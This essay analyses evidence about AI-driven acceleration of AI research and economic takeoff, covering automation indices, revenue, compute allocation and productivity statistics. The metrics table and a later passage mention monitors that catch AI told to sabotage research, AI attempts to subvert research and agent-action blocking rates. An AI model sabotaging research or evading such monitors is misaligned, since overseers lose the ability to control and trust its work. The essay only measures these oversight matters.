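AI's share of code can also rise without engineers working any faster. Suppose engineers write 100 lines of code a day, and AI then adds 400 lines that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI's share is now 80 per cent, but the engineers' original work gets done no faster. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. One reader was surprised, since the count was supposed to include only code committed to relevant repositories. Review does remove some worthless code, but a company may still approve a test or a one-off chart that wouldn't have been worth an engineer's time to write.

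Anthropic's figure also has little room left to rise. Once it nears 100 per cent, it will stay there even if research begins to accelerate sharply.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index covers coding and other parts of the research process, and it uses the 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). At level 0 AI contributes nothing, and at level 2 it assists a person who still does most of the work. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Level 5 requires little or no human involvement.

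Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and that it had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. Chan and colleagues describe the 26 per cent as work that AI completed autonomously. This slightly overstates Claude's autonomy, since people still correct and approve work at level 4.

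Chan and colleagues also date the rise from March instead of February. The accounts are compatible if the share was just under 1 per cent in February and about 1 per cent in March. February is the better month to quote because Anthropic uses it in its comparison. The chart goes back to August 2025, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

The increase looks especially large because the headline figure includes only work above a cut-off. As a rough illustration, suppose that tasks' levels of automation form a bell curve whose width doesn't change. The two August figures then imply an average level of about 3.7, and the February figure implies about 2.8. The typical task would have moved up by roughly one level, while the share at level 4 or above rose at least 26-fold.

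According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. If those models consistently overestimate AI's contribution, the index is too high, but its trend could still be right. The trend would be wrong if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if staff began to leave fuller records of what their agents did. Outside raters could check for both problems by scoring a sample of the same records.

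### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the intern as a step towards an automated AI researcher, which the company aims to build by March 2028. The definition doesn't set a required success rate or limit how much help the system may get, so outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI has met it.

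The usage data are more informative. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Agents across the research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. But running time doesn't measure useful work, and the ratio would rise if researchers simply left more agents running at once.

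The agents also still need help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025, so this increase can't show that a software loop is working with a fixed stock of chips.

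### Whether research has doubled in speed

Anthropic's test for acceleration is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. This is stricter than any measure of automation because it excludes one unusually good model and any speed-up that AI didn't cause. Anthropic has reported no such doubling in the system cards published with its new models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes a similar conclusion in the company's August risk report. AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

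METR's October assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not necessarily contradict this, because METR compared the current pace with the pace before October 2025, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be now without AI. If METR is right that AI caused about 80 per cent of the extra speed, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli believes, the figure would be below about 1.3.

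Anthropic may still be closer to doubling its overall rate of progress than it has suggested. When its staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, the company estimated that overall progress would double only if the uplift were roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its rough guess is that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and it suggests that the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a figure of around eight.

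These estimates imply very different elasticities. A 1 per cent gain in staff productivity would speed up progress by about 0.19 per cent on Anthropic's estimate, 0.33 per cent on the AI Futures model and 0.43 per cent on Redwood's guess. Staff using Anthropic's newest internal model have since estimated that it makes them about 12 times as productive. That would make progress 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's elasticity and 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's, which is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's figures. If METR's figures and Redwood's elasticity are both right, the staff are exaggerating, which is quite likely in an informal poll.

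OpenAI's data have led to a similar disagreement. The company says its agents' success rates on real research tasks of several lengths generally rose between January and July, but Naam reads its chart of those rates as flat. Success rates could stay flat even while agents improved, because researchers have been giving them higher-level work, and a six-hour task in July may have been harder than one in January. Still, success rates should rise noticeably if agents are improving faster and faster, so the chart is modest evidence against a software loop that had already taken off by July.

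### How automation can outrun progress

Automation can rise steeply while research gets only slightly faster, because AI takes over some parts of the job and not others. Suppose researchers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and AI takes over 80 per cent of that work. The same research then takes 76 per cent of the original hours, so researchers can do 1.32 times as much. In Greenblatt's model, where progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, this speeds up progress by about 16 per cent with the same chips. If reviewing the AI's code takes up another 10 per cent of the researchers' original hours, the gain falls to about 9 per cent.

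The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it thinks computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

The last stages of automation add much more than the earlier ones, as they do in models of the wider economy. In Greenblatt's model, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast if AI did 90 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, and nearly 13 times as fast at 99 per cent. Observers should therefore expect a modest speed-up, like today's, early in a research-first takeoff. Slow diffusion would also produce a modest speed-up, so the two explanations will be hard to tell apart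 until AI does most of the remaining work.

### Which measures would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The metrics are meant to show how automation affects AI progress and human oversight. They were not chosen to distinguish research-first from economy-first takeoff, and only some are useful for that.

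| Proposed metric | Value for telling the orderings apart |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Low: they measure what AI could do, not how fast research is moving |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Fairly high: if AI alone does as well as a mixed team, people may no longer be the limit |
| How often monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Little: this measures safety |
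| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Little, for the same reason |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | High: this is what a software loop produces |
| Staff surveys of AI use and productivity | Low, though repeated surveys can show a trend |
| AI's part in high-stakes research decisions | Fairly high: people may remain the limit while they make these decisions |
| How researchers spend their time | Fairly high: it shows which work still needs people |
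| Defects in AI's research output | Indirect: correcting them uses up time that AI saved |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Little |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Ambiguous |
| Division of computing power among research activities | High, if it shows a shift towards running AI researchers |
| Computing power as a share of R&D spending | Ambiguous: the investment loop would raise it too |
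| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Indirect: permission isn't the same as use |

The number of researchers at a company is an ambiguous sign of how much of its research is automated. Automation might reduce the number of people the company needs, but it can also make each person more valuable while some tasks still require humans, so the company could keep hiring until nearly all the work is automated.

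Efficiency gains are the best single measure, but an observer can't tell from them alone what caused them. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times more computation. A company that only bought more chips could therefore seem to have found better algorithms. To attribute faster gains to a software loop, an observer would also need to know that growth in the numbers of researchers and chips had not sped up.

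Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. These safety metrics are useful for judging whether people can still supervise the work, but a company could have the same number of agents in any of the three scenarios.

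Epoch AI's task list could show which parts of research still depend on people. It has over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. The US government's database of occupations describes the closest job, computer and information research scientist, in 15 very broad tasks. The first of Epoch AI's groups is probably the most useful for spotting a research-first takeoff, because if people still choose the experiments, they can hold back the rest of the research.

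OpenAI has used this list to sort its agents' output. Output in every group grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Token counts probably understate AI's part in planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes a sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Ratings on Epoch AI's scale would be more informative if companies published them separately for each group.

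Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that it is hard to know which tasks AI must take over before progress takes off. Future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research, or might not need some tasks that humans do, such as writing memos to colleagues. The list also covers only AI research. An observer trying to tell whether research or the wider economy was being transformed first would want similar ratings for ordinary jobs, because AI that led half the work in laboratories and half the work in insurance offices would fit an economy-first takeoff at least as well.

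### Models that stay inside

The gap between a company's best internal and public models depends on how long the company waits before release and how fast its models improve. If models improve by 15 ECI points a year, a four-month delay leaves the best public model 5 points behind the best internal one. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same delay leaves it 10 points behind.

A research-first takeoff could widen the gap in this way, and would also give a company reasons to wait longer before releasing a model. Chips that serve customers can't run automated researchers at the same time, and a release gives competitors a better research tool.

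But an eight-month delay at the old pace of progress would also produce a 10-point gap. A company might need the extra four months to make a model safe, or it might have enough chips to run an expensive model for its own researchers but not for millions of customers. An outsider would also need the dates and scores of successive internal models to tell whether progress had sped up or the company was only waiting longer to release models.

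Safety restrictions can also keep a model from a company's own researchers. On 7 August, OpenAI reported early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required staff to run it in more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' chip allocation fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. While such restrictions last, the best internal model may be far ahead of the public ones yet do little research, so observers who judged by that gap would overestimate the strength of any software loop.

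### What companies must report

The law does little to fill these gaps. The main frameworks are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's act partly covers internal use, since it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's act doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

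In their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting requirements either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI in research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could probably comply with all of them without disclosing whether its algorithms were improving faster. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, which could go to officials and outside auditors and could cover efficiency gains, the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, and how companies divide R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Confidential reports would reveal less to competitors than published ones, but they wouldn't help ordinary observers unless the government released at least industry-wide totals.

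For now, most of the evidence depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will have access comparable to employees'. OpenAI says that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and that it will keep reporting its own progress even without such a law. Regular publication would make it harder for companies to release figures only when they are flattering, especially if outsiders could check the method.

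*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits. If the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26 to 60 per cent, outsiders would have no published standard for deciding whether Anthropic should slow down.

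## Revenue, investment and the use of computing power

AI companies can choose which research metrics to publish, but a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish its accounts. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 and added another quarter's figures in November. As a result, the public evidence is now better for the investment loop, in which sales fund chips that are used to build better models, than for the software loop. Accounts can show who paid for a company's chips, but not how much those chips improved its models.

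### Sales

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The company's run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year, reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up from $71 billion a month before (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Share Price*, 2026).

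Growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. But 47 per cent a quarter compounds to about 4.6-fold a year, and October's rate, if it continued, would compound to nearly fivefold a year.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Its audited accounts for 2025 were leaked, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the revenue in them as $13.07 billion. For 2026 there are only run rates from the press, and one of these was about $20 billion too high. In August, Bloomberg reported a run rate of more than $40 billion. OpenAI later told investors that revenue had grown by 70 per cent, and they applied this growth to the $40 billion to get almost $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts the September figure at roughly $50 billion. The growth was apparently measured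 from the start of July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026), which would make the correct starting point about $29 billion.

| Figure | Amount | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | From a regulatory filing, but unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | The company's own calculation, from a short period |
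| OpenAI, revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited, but leaked, and now old |
| OpenAI, run rate in September 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report, calculated by a different method from Anthropic's |

Anthropic's revenue also includes the cut its cloud partners take. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Partner fees and marketing together came to about 19 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, so removing the partners' cut would lower the total by less than a fifth.

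Anthropic's revenue growth comes mainly from existing customers. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that these customers now spend about nine times what they did a year ago. Total revenue over the past 12 months was about 13 times the previous year's. If the two figures cover the same kinds of customer, existing customers account for roughly 70 per cent of sales. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from just over 950 to more than 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. These firms have adopted AI quickly, but they are still a tiny minority of businesses.

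### Revenue as a share of GDP

In September the two companies' run rates came to about $121 billion. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, and dividing by $30 trillion gives 0.40 per cent. If revenue grows *g*-fold a year and GDP stands still, the time until revenue equals some target percentage of GDP is

years = ln(target / 0.40) / ln *g*

At threefold annual growth, the ratio reaches 1 per cent after ln(2.5) / ln(3), or about 0.8 years, in the summer of 2027. It reaches 10 per cent after about 2.9 years, in the late summer of 2029.

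| Yearly growth in revenue | Years until 1 per cent of GDP | Years until 10 per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 4.6-fold | 0.6 | 2.1 |

OpenAI's run rate was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*, so it has been growing about threefold a year. Growth in the middle row is therefore slower than the two companies' combined recent pace. The dates hardly depend on the exact GDP figure. Using a GDP of $32 trillion would delay each date in that row by three weeks, and GDP growth of 5 per cent a year in money terms would delay the second by less than two months. The dates depend far more on the rate of revenue growth, and nobody knows whether it can last. At 10 per cent of GDP, customers would be paying the two companies $3 trillion a year.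 They could hardly spend that much without reorganising a great deal of ordinary work, so the other signs of an economy-first takeoff should appear well before then.

GDP counts value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms, so the ratio isn't AI's share of GDP. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion of its $17.0 billion in revenue on computing power and infrastructure. If it bought all of that from other firms, its value added was at most $7.1 billion, or 42 per cent of revenue. Its suppliers' value added counts towards US GDP only where it is produced in the United States, and the chips mostly come from Taiwan. Some of Anthropic's customers are also abroad.

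Most of the revenue comes from businesses, so it can also grow without raising GDP. If a law firm pays $1 million for Claude and its fees and other costs stay the same, Anthropic's revenue rises by $1 million, the law firm's value added falls by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the firm gets more work done or frees up people who then produce something elsewhere.

Revenue can also understate what AI is worth. If a company pays $100 for code that would otherwise have taken $1,000 of an engineer's time, Anthropic's revenue includes only the $100. Free users add nothing to revenue, however much they benefit. Price cuts have a similar effect. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model reduced the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price. A customer who kept doing the same work would get the same value but pay Anthropic less. The ratio is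 therefore useful for tracking how quickly AI sales are growing relative to the economy, but much less useful for judging how much AI has changed the economy.

### Who pays for the chips

Only chips bought with money from sales complete the investment loop. Chips that investors pay for may complete it eventually, if customers turn up.

Anthropic's revenue covered about 11 per cent of its operating costs in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 96 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. In those nine months, it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $33.2 billion. The business also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used, according to Sacra, a research site that covers private companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it.

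Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over the same nine months is a $94.3 billion accounting charge that took no cash out of the company. Anthropic had borrowed from investors using notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

According to its leaked accounts, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025. Sales covered about 38 per cent of them, nearly the same share as at Anthropic that year. OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since, but its 2026 costs are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its sales now cover its costs, as Anthropic's do.

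Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Compute costs were 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter. For the $70.7 billion to be no larger a share, Anthropic would need revenue of about $122 billion that year, one and a half times its October run rate. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would reach nearly $200 billion that year. If revenue stayed at its October run rate, the compute bill would take 87 per cent of it.

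Anthropic has committed to pay about $447.5 billion for computing power before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is more than all its customers currently pay it. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. Its SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Most of the others require payment even if Anthropic doesn't need the capacity.

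Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, which comes to about $79 billion before fees. It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners. Together, that is about three times what customers paid it in the first nine months of the year. Customers paid for nearly all of this year's costs, but most of the money for the next expansion could come from investors who expect growth and bear the risk that it won't happen.

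Cloud companies take a similar risk earlier, because they have to build a data centre before they can rent it out. The construction counts as capital spending, while Anthropic and OpenAI record only the rent. In early 2025 Microsoft announced that it would spend $80 billion that year on AI data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $17.7 billion of revenue in 2025, less than a quarter of that amount. Microsoft has other AI customers, and a data centre earns money for years, so the comparison doesn't show that the spending was unprofitable. But sales of AI could not have paid for the construction at the time. The large cloud companies could afford it because they have profitable older businesses, such as software, advertising and online shopping.

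An observer also has to avoid counting the same money twice. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google is also both an investor and a supplier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that the cloud companies also resell Claude and compete with it. If Amazon invested $10 billion and Anthropic spent it all on Amazon's servers, Amazon would report $10 billion more in cloud revenue even though nobody outside the two companies had bought anything. The best measure of demand for testing the investment loop is what final users pay, although some of those users are start-ups spending their own investors' money.

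### Research or customers

Apart from how much computing power a company buys, observers can check how it divides that power between internal research and customers. The research share should grow in a research-first takeoff, because running another automated researcher becomes worth more than serving another customer, and the customer share should grow in an economy-first one.

The best figures are for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the prospectus to estimate how the company divides its computing power between research and customers. Because the accounts don't separate every cost, the estimate is an upper limit for the customer share and a lower limit for the research share.

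| Anthropic's spending on computing power | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51 per cent | 66 per cent |

Taken at face value, this is the change to expect in a research-first takeoff, and it happened while revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic also says customers want more computing power than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers, yet it put most of its computing power into work that brought in no immediate revenue. Serving a few more customers might have earned less per dollar than that average, but the company evidently thinks research is worth a lot of lost sales.

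The customer share fell mainly because serving became much cheaper relative to what customers paid, even as use of Claude grew rapidly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.14 for each dollar of serving costs. At that rate, earning its early 2026 revenue would have required $14.3 billion in serving costs, more than its whole compute bill. The research category is also broad enough to include training the next model for sale, which a company would do in an economy-first takeoff as well.

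Outsiders used to know little about how AI companies divided their computing power. In early 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guessed that the companies used about 60 per cent of it for customers, 30 per cent for training the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. It called these numbers extremely rough, and the customer share was much too high for Anthropic.

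Epoch AI estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments and other training that never reached a public product, rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. These estimates show that experiments can take up most of a developer's research compute without any software loop, since they date from before AI could do much research. A better test would be the share of compute used to run AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

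The closest figure is from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement doesn't give the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't now exceed 100 per cent. At 1 per cent, AI coding would use little compute compared with experiments, while at 50 per cent it would have displaced many of them. The statement also omits how OpenAI divides its total computing power between research and customers.

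By August, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 or more of AI each day, which suggests that researchers' use of AI takes up a fairly small share of the company's computing power. If, say, 2,000 researchers each used $600 worth on 250 days a year, the total would be $300 million, or less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's spending in 2025. The true figure could be several times higher, because a few very heavy users would raise the average without changing the median. But their use would have to be extremely heavy for the total to take up most of the company's research compute.

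The share may well start low, because automated researchers and experiments need the same chips, so each extra copy of an AI researcher means fewer experiments. This explains why a company might automate much of its coding and still give most of its research compute to experiments. But an AI can also save chips by writing faster code or stopping a bad experiment early. Inference Magazine therefore goes too far in arguing that a company short of chips for experiments should run no copies at all if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

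### How the loops overlap

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, which could explain some of its recent speed-up without any help from AI. In Greenblatt's model, progress depends on R&D compute to the power of 0.45, so a fivefold increase doubles the pace if ideas don't become harder to find. A researcher on Google's Gemini team guessed that the project would go perhaps five times faster with ten times more computing power. This implies a power of 0.7, and a fivefold increase would then triple the pace. Anthropic's research compute was probably already growing quickly before 2025, though, and it can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Even so, the figures are consistent with Tadepalli's argument that extra chips caused much of the speed-up METR found.

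Revenue growth this fast is some evidence against a pure research-first takeoff, in which sales would lag. It is stronger evidence against slow diffusion, because customers who took years to start using better models would not increase their spending ninefold in one year. The combined run rate has also passed the $100 billion mark in Christiano's revenue argument, which favours a slow takeoff by a factor of three.

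But sales can also grow under the research-first view. A laboratory can sell one model while it uses a better one for research, and it needs money for chips. Much of what customers buy is programming ability, which is also the skill that AI research needs most. Bloomberg's sources attributed OpenAI's faster growth partly to its coding software, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, and Anthropic's business customers use Claude largely to write software and do office work. An AI that becomes much better at programming will raise revenue and speed up research at about the same time. Sales are also still only 0.4 per cent of GDP, which is consistent with little having changed outside the software industry.

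Anthropic's plans involve both loops. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with the company warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo quotes a new passage in the November version, in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies must warn investors about risks in a prospectus, so the passage may overstate the likelihood. But it goes further than the company's August risk report, and the accompanying accounts show customers paying for nearly all of the year's costs. Most likely, an investment loop is running inside at least one company, as in the single-firm version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, and is paying for an attempt to start a software loop.

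A slowdown in spending would help observers tell the two kinds of takeoff apart, because only the software loop could keep accelerating without new chips. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue growth fell sharply, but the company's compute bill rose by about 78 per cent from the previous quarter, partly because it paid more for chips at short notice. That quarter therefore does not provide the test. Money from the share sale may keep compute spending growing for several years, even if sales disappoint.

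## Output, productivity, wages and jobs

Company accounts describe the firms that make AI, but an observer needs national statistics to tell whether AI is changing work elsewhere. In late 2026, the American figures show an investment boom, somewhat faster productivity growth and a shortage of jobs for some young workers, but nothing close to explosive growth.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics should move before an AI-driven explosion in growth. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his model, whether growth gets that high depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital replaces more of the other inputs as it improves. Because it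 can also help to produce more of itself, growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly limit overall growth.

Explosive growth can take decades to arrive even under favourable assumptions. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed labour force, capital that improved by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth exploded only after about 70 years. By then wages were also growing extremely fast, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

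He then proposed six tests and applied them to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | An elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Total factor productivity grew by 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
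| The capital share is rising | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | It was, with especially strong growth in intellectual property | Positive |
| Official figures are missing a surge in productivity | Industries that use information technology showed no general surge | Negative |

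Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and concluded that a singularity was probably a century or more away.

These tests suit an economy-first takeoff better, because Nordhaus modelled machines that replace labour throughout the economy, not research that speeds up further research. He also warned that productivity growth could rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The Stanford tracker

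The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a regularly updated version of this exercise called the Transformation Tracker, originally the Takeoff Tracker. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the capital-to-output ratio and, because of poor data, two other tests. One used estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which are hard to keep up to date and to interpret. The other looked for productivity gains that official accounts miss, which the lab hopes to add later using its own broader measure of output.

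It then added other series to make 12 indicators. Two of them measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital rather than labour, counting the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines would make both the product and the machines used to produce it, without human labour. One indicator tracks the share for electronics, and the other for whichever industry has the highest.

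| Evidence of transformation, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; both supply-chain measures |
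| Contradictory | None |

Only one grade had changed since the June version, when real interest rates were neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the indicator's history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it. The lab then generates many artificial histories with the same behaviour. It refits the trend to each one, to allow for error in the original estimate, and simulates what might have happened after 2019. It centres the simulated values on the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year. The lab then compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A latest average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the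 20th as contradictory evidence.

If AI had no effect and none of the 12 indicators had a trend, about 20 per cent of them, or 2.4, would still reach the mild or strong grade by chance. The actual number is six. But several of the indicators measure closely related things, such as software's place in the capital stock, so these are not six separate pieces of evidence.

The capital share's strong grade is particularly weak evidence, because the share was rising long before modern AI. Suppose it rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, Nordhaus's estimate for the period since 1990, and typically differs from its trend by about 1 point. By 2026 it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level. A strong grade would require a rise of only about 1.6 points. On the old trend, the share would have passed that threshold in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

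The lab made this choice deliberately because it treats the persistence of a trend as evidence. An AI takeoff would keep the capital share rising, but so could whatever was raising it before, so a continued rise is about as likely without a takeoff as with one. A rise well above the old trend would be more informative.

More recent data show capital's share still rising. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour received 53.0 per cent of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47 per cent for everything else. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth became explosive when capital's share passed 80 per cent. At the rate he measured after 2000, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach that level, so the record low roughly fits his original schedule.

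### Building data centres and using AI

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output actually rose by about 1.1 per cent over the three months. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and fell from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 per cent two quarters later (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

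Much of the recent US growth came from building and equipping data centres. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Software investment rose by 9.6 per cent. Consumers also spent more, so AI was not the only cause of the growth.

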